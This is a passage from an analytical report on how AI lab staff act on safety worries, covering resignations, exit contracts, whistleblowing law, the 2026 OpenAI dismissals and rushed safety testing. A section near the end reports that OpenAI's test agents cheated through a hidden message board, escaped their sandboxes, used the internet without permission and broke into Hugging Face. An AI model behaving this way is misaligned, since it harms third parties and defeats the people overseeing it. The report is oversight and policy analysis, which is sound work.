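D = (h − h′) − (s − s′) + o

Here h is how much the person's work adds to the danger, and s is how much it improves safety. The terms h′ and s′ are the same quantities for whoever takes over the job, and o is the good the person would do elsewhere. A worried employee resigns if w × D is greater than k, where w is the strength of the worry and k is how much the employee would personally lose by leaving.

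The numbers in these two examples are invented. A pretraining engineer adds 10 units of danger, and a replacement would add 9. Neither does any safety work, and the engineer could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, so D = 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. A safety researcher adds 2 units of danger, as would a replacement, but the researcher contributes 6 units of safety and the replacement would contribute 2. The researcher could do 3 units of good elsewhere, so D = 0 − 4 + 3 = −1.

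Doubling both people's worry doubles the engineer's reason to leave, from 2 to 4. It also doubles the researcher's reason to stay, because w × D falls from −1 to −2. If a lab had equal numbers of each type, a survey might show little connection between worry and resignation, even though both types were acting on their worry. If METR offered the researcher enough access to raise o from 3 to 5, D would rise to 1, and a researcher who was already worried enough would leave without becoming more afraid of AI.

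Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and staff are tempted to choose values that justify staying. But a survey could ask them whether they think the risk would rise or fall if they left. Their answers should predict resignation better than their views on how dangerous AI is, especially among people who have another job to go to.

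## Reporting wrongdoing: exit contracts, internal channels and the dismissals at OpenAI

Worried employees who stay at a lab can report a danger to the company or to a regulator, and those who leave can describe it in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose stock they had already earned.

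### The exit contracts

AI labs pay staff partly in stock that vests, which means it becomes theirs in stages over several years. People who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. But documents that Vox obtained in May 2024 allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested stock of former employees who did not sign its exit papers. Those who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the promise existed. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the share sales it organised, which were almost the only way to turn stock in a private company into cash.

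Because of the secrecy term, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee said nothing because they were content or because they had signed the exit contract. The number of public critics before May 2024 is therefore a poor measure of how many departing employees were worried.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested stock by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit contract, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he also refused. Nobody has published how many people received the contract, so the share who signed is unknown. Signing is also weak evidence that someone was unconcerned about AI risk, since a person frightened of AI might have signed and given the money to safety research.

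After Vox's first report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and he had not known about the clause. Vox then published documents he had signed that contained the clause, though his signature does not prove he had read it. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the condition and told most former employees they were free to criticise the company.

The Information reports that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI. Their complaint became public in July 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the contracts appeared to require staff to get OpenAI's permission before raising concerns with a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and published a whistleblowing policy a few months later.

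Anthropic also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, used an arbitration clause in 2025 to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a line that Sayidali and colleagues quote, the signers wrote that sweeping confidentiality terms "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they argued, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked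 AI companies to promise four things:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested stock;
- to create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

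The fourth promise is the most demanding for a company, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employer could reasonably fear that an employee who had merely lost an argument would publish its secrets. The signers could answer that the company can avoid this by providing a channel that people trust.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 1 | 4 | 5 |
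| Former staff | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The only current employee who gave their name worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. OpenAI had 770 employees the previous November and had grown since then, so these four were at most about 0.5% of its staff.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by October 2026. That is 3.8% of the workforce on LinkedIn's figures, at least seven times the share who signed in 2024. Signing was less risky in 2026 because OpenAI had endorsed the letter, whereas the 2024 signers were accusing their employers of silencing people. The lower risk may explain only part of the increase, since concern about AI had probably also grown.

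### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that was conducting an external examination of the breach at OpenAI's request. Balesni was also trying to get several labs to commit to preserving monitorability, meaning people's ability to read a model's written reasoning and check it for signs of bad behaviour.

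OpenAI says it investigated and found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the three dismissed researchers had each broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

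The three researchers dispute this. Each has described the reason that OpenAI gave in private.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, and board members and executives knew about the work |
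| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also deny a rumour that they leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and say the leak damaged their own work on monitorability. Another rumour concerned the sharing of a memo written for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

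OpenAI has published no details of the violations, so outsiders cannot check them. This does not show that the violations were invented, because employers often keep such details private for legal reasons. Balesni invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing, but predicted that it would not because he thought the stated reasons were a pretext. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

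Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have given METR information that he thought a proper investigation needed but that OpenAI considered confidential. The three researchers write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its rules "in real time", conditions in which honest misunderstandings are most likely. Wang's case is different, because neither side says that her email access had anything to do with METR.

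Some documents could help settle the dispute. Comparing Korbak's messages to METR with the rules in force when he sent them would show whether he broke any. OpenAI's records of similar breaches in other departments would show whether it usually dismisses people for them. If staff there got only warnings, the researchers' claim of a pretext would look much stronger.

The events before the dismissals give some reason to suspect OpenAI's motive, but they do not reveal it. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about new reporting that the company may have limited the outside audit. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, notes that Altman praised "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September. About two weeks later OpenAI signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an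 outside evaluator, and two days after that it dismissed the three researchers. Koch runs a group that supports whistleblowers and Turner had resigned from Google in protest, so neither is neutral.

Earlier cases at OpenAI followed a similar course. By his account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner gave the board a memo about the risk that spies could steal the company's models, and HR then gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the cause. Sayidali and colleagues report that in early 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In each case OpenAI gave a reason other than the concern the employee had raised. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were retaliation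 or ordinary discipline, since people who object to their employer's decisions sometimes break unrelated rules too.

### Whether the dismissals silenced others

Korbak and his co-authors write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang warned remaining staff that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI's research leadership told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and said it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. These included keeping the company's promise to bring in outside evaluators and telling staff clearly how they may work with them.

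Dismissals can discourage dissent even if they were justified. Staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke have to guess what is safe. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested stock thinks objecting carries a 1% risk of dismissal, which is an expected loss of $20,000. If the news from October raises that estimate to 5%, the expected loss becomes $100,000, and the engineer may stay silent despite being as worried about AI as before.

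So far, the evidence that the dismissals discouraged staff from speaking comes mostly from the three researchers' own statements, and they have reason to emphasise this effect. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since people familiar with the labs' internal debates still talked to Axios in November. But they talked anonymously, which is consistent with being afraid.

A better test would compare the labs over time. If OpenAI's staff raised 40 concerns under their own names in the three months before the dismissals and 20 in the three months after, while the number at Anthropic stayed level, fear would be a likely cause of the drop. A rise in anonymous reports at OpenAI would strengthen that conclusion. The companies could make this comparison from records they presumably already keep.

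### Where a report goes

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, according to its *Raising concerns policy*, a post about its first published rules for raising concerns. Anthropic published a policy around the end of 2025. OpenAI then issued a longer version of its policy, dated 12 January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the new version "the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies" in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

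OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of the company's safety policies. Safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new dangers from a more capable model.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Usually investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
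| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Formal investigation? | Yes | No |
| Deadline for an update | Normally 30 days | None given |
| Who may hear of it higher up | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |

An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous could therefore have their complaint closed because the right executives had considered the matter, even if those executives reached the wrong answer. OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a technical decision. The channel should work well for someone whose warning never reached the decision makers, but less well for someone who thinks the decision makers are reckless.

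The same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and improper access to systems as misconduct. OpenAI promises not to punish staff for reporting to outside authorities, but it defines these as government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. METR is a private nonprofit, so this promise would not have protected Korbak if he told METR more than OpenAI had authorised.

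At Anthropic, a report that the company has broken its own safety framework goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that framework. Staff can send it anonymously through an outside platform from a personal device. The officer is well qualified to judge the report but may have approved the decision it criticises.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff rely on Google's general code of conduct, which lists several reporting channels and includes a promise not to retaliate.

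The independence of the people who receive reports is a problem across the industry. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier system because it was run by the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), labs' answers about who oversees their systems included compliance and legal departments, in some cases together with HR and a board committee. Of these, a board committee is the least likely to answer to the executives a report might accuse.

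### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting procedures. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one who found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Some suspected that reporting was pointless or a trap. At least one former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took a training course on whistleblowing, which would discourage a cautious person from finding out how to report.

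AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what share made each claim. People who distrust their employer are also more likely to talk to a whistleblower group, so the interviews show that these problems exist at some labs but not how common they are. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an unnamed AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their policies.

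In 2026 AIWI opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers the concerns staff know of, how they judge them, which channels they would use and what stops them from speaking up. Coventry University's ethics board approved the design. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The survey could show how many respondents know of something worth reporting, which would be new. But AIWI says it does not intend to compare labs, and it may not be able to, because all the questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. The survey is also anonymous, which makes honest answers more likely but prevents anyone from checking later whether the most worried respondents reported, resigned or did nothing.

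*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, published in October 2026. It found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing stock. The survey also found that 72% would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. If the 82% and 72% figures describe the same respondents, at least 54% (82 + 72 − 100) had kept quiet and would also support a pause.

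This is weak evidence about frontier labs. Mousicos does not say how the agency found its respondents, and "AI workers" can include people at any company that uses AI. Someone who once held back a doubt about a sales claim would count among the 82%, even if they had raised serious safety concerns on other occasions.

### What the law protects

Two laws now deal specifically with reports about frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the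 state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person in the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many staff. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance may not qualify.

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It protects people who go public, including to the press, only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

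Neither law fully covers a danger that breaks no rule. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. If an employee had realised beforehand that the model might escape from its test environment and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether US law would have protected them. Federal protection for private-sector staff mostly applies to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts.

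The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it was still awaiting a vote in August.

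The table is a simplified guide to what each would protect, assuming the employee has evidence and holds a job that SB 53 covers.

| What the employee reports | SB 53 | EU law | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab broke its published safety framework | Yes | If this also breaks EU law | If this creates a specific danger |
| A model poses a specific risk of killing more than 50 people | Yes | If the lab has broken EU law | Yes |
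| A model poses a specific but smaller danger | Not unless the lab broke the act | If the lab has broken EU law | Yes, if substantial |
| AI companies in general are moving too fast | No | No | Probably not |

The last row describes the most common worry among the people who signed letters and resigned in 2026. Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction, for example, concerns future systems, so it would not give him a specific danger to report to a regulator. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that even a law focused on public health might not clearly cover newer risks such as AI persuasion.

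### What silence can mean

Most lab staff who worry about AI risk have never publicly reported anything. They may be afraid, not know what reporting channels exist, have resolved the problem internally, or have nothing to report, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Reason for silence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear | Reports rise when protection improves, and people with the most unvested stock report least |
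| Not knowing the channels | Staff cannot say where to report, and reports rise after training |
| Problems settled internally | Records show that managers changed decisions after informal objections |
| Nothing to report | Staff describe their worries in confidence and name no breach or specific danger |

Results from other industries suggest that most worried lab staff who stay silent may have nothing to report. If 100 worried lab staff resembled the employees in Oelrich's survey, about 20 would know of something reportable and 8 of those would report it. Of the 92 who stayed silent, only 12 would have something to report. The 8 reports would probably stay inside the company, out of public view. The real proportions at AI labs could be very different, because staff there see dangers that are new and hard to classify.

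OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 removed a large financial threat from many former employees at once, which makes it a rough test of whether that threat was the main thing keeping them quiet. If it was, many should have spoken up soon afterwards. Eight former employees of the two labs signed the "right to warn" letter, two of them anonymously, and some others later criticised OpenAI in public, but there was no large increase in disclosures. Those who stayed silent may still have feared breaking their confidentiality agreements or harming their careers, so this result is evidence only against the non-disparagement agreements being the main cause of their silence.

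There is more evidence that staff raise problems internally than that doing so solves them. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter inside their company. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says nearly all of them tried an official channel before going to the press. Both groups leave out staff whose managers fixed the problem, since they probably had no reason to take it outside the company.

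Staff who are silent in public can still talk to outsiders in private. In March 2024, TIME covered a report by Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some lab employees said that safety came second to speed. One worried that their lab could not contain a highly capable system, which the lab thought it might build soon. This was two months before the exit contracts became public, when almost no current employee was saying such things openly. Gladstone did not publish how many lab employees it interviewed or how many of them were worried, so its report shows that private concern existed but not how widespread it was.

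The simplest missing evidence is the number of whistleblowing reports each company receives. According to AIWI, no major AI company publishes this number or what happens to the reports, whereas 54% of the companies in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms published statistics on whistleblowing. A high number would not necessarily be a bad sign for a lab. In a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, cited by AIWI, firms with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Staff may report more when they expect the company to act.

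California may publish the first figures on reports by AI lab staff. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual summary, starting in 2027, of the reports that employees submit under the act. The summary will not include reports that staff made only inside their companies, so a low number could mean that the internal channels work or that few people know about the attorney general's hotline. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the labs to publish their own counts, how often a report changed a decision, and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later.

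## Following safety procedures when they cost time

Much of what keeps AI safe inside a lab is routine work, such as running the tests the company promised, recording bad results, and asking for more time if the tests are unfinished near launch day. Bao found that perceived risk did not predict whether AI scientists planned to adopt one fairly mild practice, but people don't always do what they plan. Surveys of tech workers and the public record of missed or rushed tests give more direct evidence of what staff do.

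### What tech workers say they did

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) describes a survey of 1,010 UK tech workers that Doteveryone, a British think tank, commissioned in early 2019. The survey asked whether respondents had ever seen a decision at work about a technology that they felt could harm people or society. The 287 who said yes then chose from a list of things they might have done about it.

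| | All tech workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen such a decision | 28% | 59% |
| Of those, left the company as a result | 18% | 27% |
| Left over such a decision, as a share of everyone | 5% | 16% |
| Of those who reported a concern, had it resolved satisfactorily | 79% | 93% |

Among the 287, 51% raised the matter with colleagues, 47% with a manager or HR, and 29% with an outside body. Only 10% did nothing. The 47% is close to the 42% of witnesses in Oelrich's survey who said they had reported an economic crime.

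The 16% figure for leaving is harder to reconcile with resignations at frontier labs. If the AI workers had averaged ten years in their careers, it would mean that about 1.6% left each year over a harmful product, which is 40 to 80 times the rate of publicly explained resignations at the three big labs in 2026. Many people presumably leave without publicly explaining why. The survey also counted any kind of harm, including addictive features and job losses, and people may remember a departure as more principled than it was.

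The AI figures come from a small group. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job over a harmful decision, so the 16% represents at most that many. Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey* describes the sample as an online panel whose members filled in a ten-minute questionnaire.

The AI figures are also hard to reconcile. If 93% of those who reported a concern had it resolved, at most 7% of the AI workers who saw a harmful decision can have reported it without getting it resolved. Yet 27% left. At least 20 percentage points of that group must have left without reporting anything, or left even though their concern was resolved. Some may have been thinking of several incidents. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that AI companies resolve nearly every concern.

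Miller and Coldicutt also found a gap between what tech workers value and what they spend time on. Although 79% agreed that it is important to consider a new technology's consequences for society, respondents ranked anticipating those consequences as the lowest priority in their work. When they did consider the consequences, they relied mainly on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches. 15% of all tech workers named the company's focus on revenue and growth as the greatest obstacle, compared with 23% of AI workers and 30% of those who had quit. AI workers were also more likely to name their own or their colleagues' lack of interest (15%, compared with 8% overall).

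### Concern without authority

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 on five continents. The engineers' worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Many had tried to address their concerns, but were usually stopped by their own insecure position or the company's incentives. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not fix the problem they had identified.

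A worry about a bug is much easier to resolve than a worry about the whole business, which may explain why this finding sounds gloomier than Doteveryone's 79%. Neither study shows how often a company backs down when an objection threatens a product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali and colleagues, is a qualitative study of people whose job is to get ethical considerations into AI products, so it describes obstacles without measuring how common they are. These workers found it hard to get attention when their colleagues were preparing a launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, but ethical problems can rarely be measured, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. They had no formal power to block anything, so they had to persuade people one at a time, at personal risk. Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, meaning that a company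 has a policy but does not follow it in practice.

The people in that study had taken jobs in AI ethics, so indifference probably doesn't explain the gap between policy and practice. If a lab doesn't follow its own rules, the staff responsible for those rules may care about them most.

There is little recent evidence to add. In Movchan Agency's 2026 survey, 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting, while Doteveryone found that only 10% did nothing. Both could be right despite the apparent contradiction, since a person can stay silent in one meeting and go to a manager about something else.

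### GPT-4 in India and a week to test GPT-4o

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. It did so without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the model.

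OpenAI's nonprofit directors found out about the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had brought it up during the meeting. So at least one employee told someone with authority, but only after the test had begun. Kokotajlo said that once the safety board knew about the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

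The second case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the first big launch under its new safety framework. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

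The Journal also reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, however, rated the model's persuasiveness a "medium" risk, and the company's framework permitted release at that level. The hurry may therefore have done no harm in this case, although testers could not have known that beforehand.

OpenAI's testers gave up sleep to finish a safety procedure for GPT-4o on a schedule that other people had set. Some of them complained, but OpenAI released the model on time anyway. Someone counting lapses would record this as a case of OpenAI staff hurrying a safety procedure, even though the lapse was in the schedule and the testers had made a personal sacrifice for safety.

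Testing schedules apparently got no easier. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers given only days would miss capabilities that take that long to find, however worried they are about risk.

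### Anthropic's four departures from its own rules

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. After a year the company checked how well it had followed the policy, and in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of how well a model works on its own, without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
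- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A model can then seem less dangerous than it is.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to cover models trained with about six times as much effective computing power.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It did not say who had noticed them or whether anyone had objected, so they don't show whether worried staff behaved differently from others. Anthropic said the three extra days let its teams run better tests. If so, missing the deadline was the more careful choice. The omission of some test techniques seems more serious, because it could have hidden a danger.

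Anthropic then doubled the policy's required interval between tests to six months and said that its rules needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. These changes may have been sensible corrections to a first draft, but a company's compliance record can improve this way without more testing, because conduct that broke the old rule can satisfy the new one.

Later revisions raise the same difficulty. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its riskier models, so that it no longer had to cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company did so without meeting a 2023 requirement about its plans for the next, more dangerous tier of models. Anthropic had dropped that requirement in an earlier revision, so the release did not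 breach the rules in force at the time. The company discusses the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. The new one relies on published safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to build on what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. An employee who thinks a pause is necessary can still argue for one, but the policy's text now offers less support.

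### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff had several chances to notice something was wrong before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents taking cybersecurity tests used a hidden message board through May and June to swap ideas for cheating. Staff spotted one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but nobody noticed when the agents broke out again two days later.

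Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives more of the sequence, based on OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The on-call staff traced it to agents that were using the board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided the test did not need to stop.

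That decision is the clearest known case of lab staff choosing whether to interrupt work for safety, but it may not reflect indifference. The people on call may have thought they were seeing an ordinary network fault, believed they had contained the problem, or doubted that they had the authority to halt an expensive test. No public account records how worried about AI they were.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was warned its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", after early tests showed that its safeguards were inadequate. Staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened. Newport does not say who gave the warning, and the staff's lack of surprise may partly be hindsight. If the report is right, though, the company had evidence of the risk and continued.

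The attack may have triggered a further obligation. Experts quoted in a July Fortune article (Nolan, 2026) thought the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policies required it to act.

Outside investigators did not establish who had known what. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They investigated the agents, not the staff. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited METR's review to 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the decision of 27 June.

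According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by outsiders. This proposal is mainly about why agents misbehave, but the logs would also be the best evidence yet on how staff follow safety procedures if they recorded who noticed each incident, whom they told and how long it took anyone to act.

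California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's culture. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. Ignoring the signs would reflect very differently on staff than missing them, because they could only ignore signs they had seen.

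OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. An earlier suit by the Florida Attorney General over harm to ChatGPT's users likewise alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

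One of OpenAI's changes directly affects the kind of choice made on 27 June. CyberScoop reports that staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Previously, someone on call had to decide to stop a test and perhaps justify the lost time. The automatic pause means an employee needs less courage, and less concern about AI, to do the safe thing.

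### What a company's score leaves out

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

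| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| Apple (lowest) | 4 | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. Even if the other five had all scored 66.7%, the average would have been only 20.8%.

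Scoring involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. They would have agreed on roughly 50% by chance, since about half the answers were positive. The whole team then discussed the disagreements.

The indicator most relevant to staff is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, and OpenAI did not, although it had the highest overall score.

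Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company's staff follow procedures. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they chose to publish, and gave credit for a good step even when the company also did something that contradicted it. OpenAI could earn the same points for testing its models whether its testers had six months or nine days. A company could also do careful work without publishing it and earn no points.

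One person's worry changes what a company does only if someone notices a problem, objects to it, and persuades whoever has the authority to act. In an invented example, staff notice a problem 90% of the time, those who notice object 80% of the time, and managers respond to an objection by agreeing to a delay 20% of the time. The company then delays in 14% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2). If greater concern led everyone who noticed to object, it would still delay in only 18% of cases. If managers instead agreed 60% of the time, it would delay in 43%, with staff no more worried than before.

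Noticing a safety problem takes time, which the GPT-4o testers lacked. Whether staff object depends partly on incentives, such as bonuses and stock that reward a launch. Whether the lab then agrees to a delay depends on who has authority and what they would lose by waiting. Two labs with equally worried staff could therefore have very different safety records, and a lab could have a good record because of one cautious executive.

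### When objections changed a release

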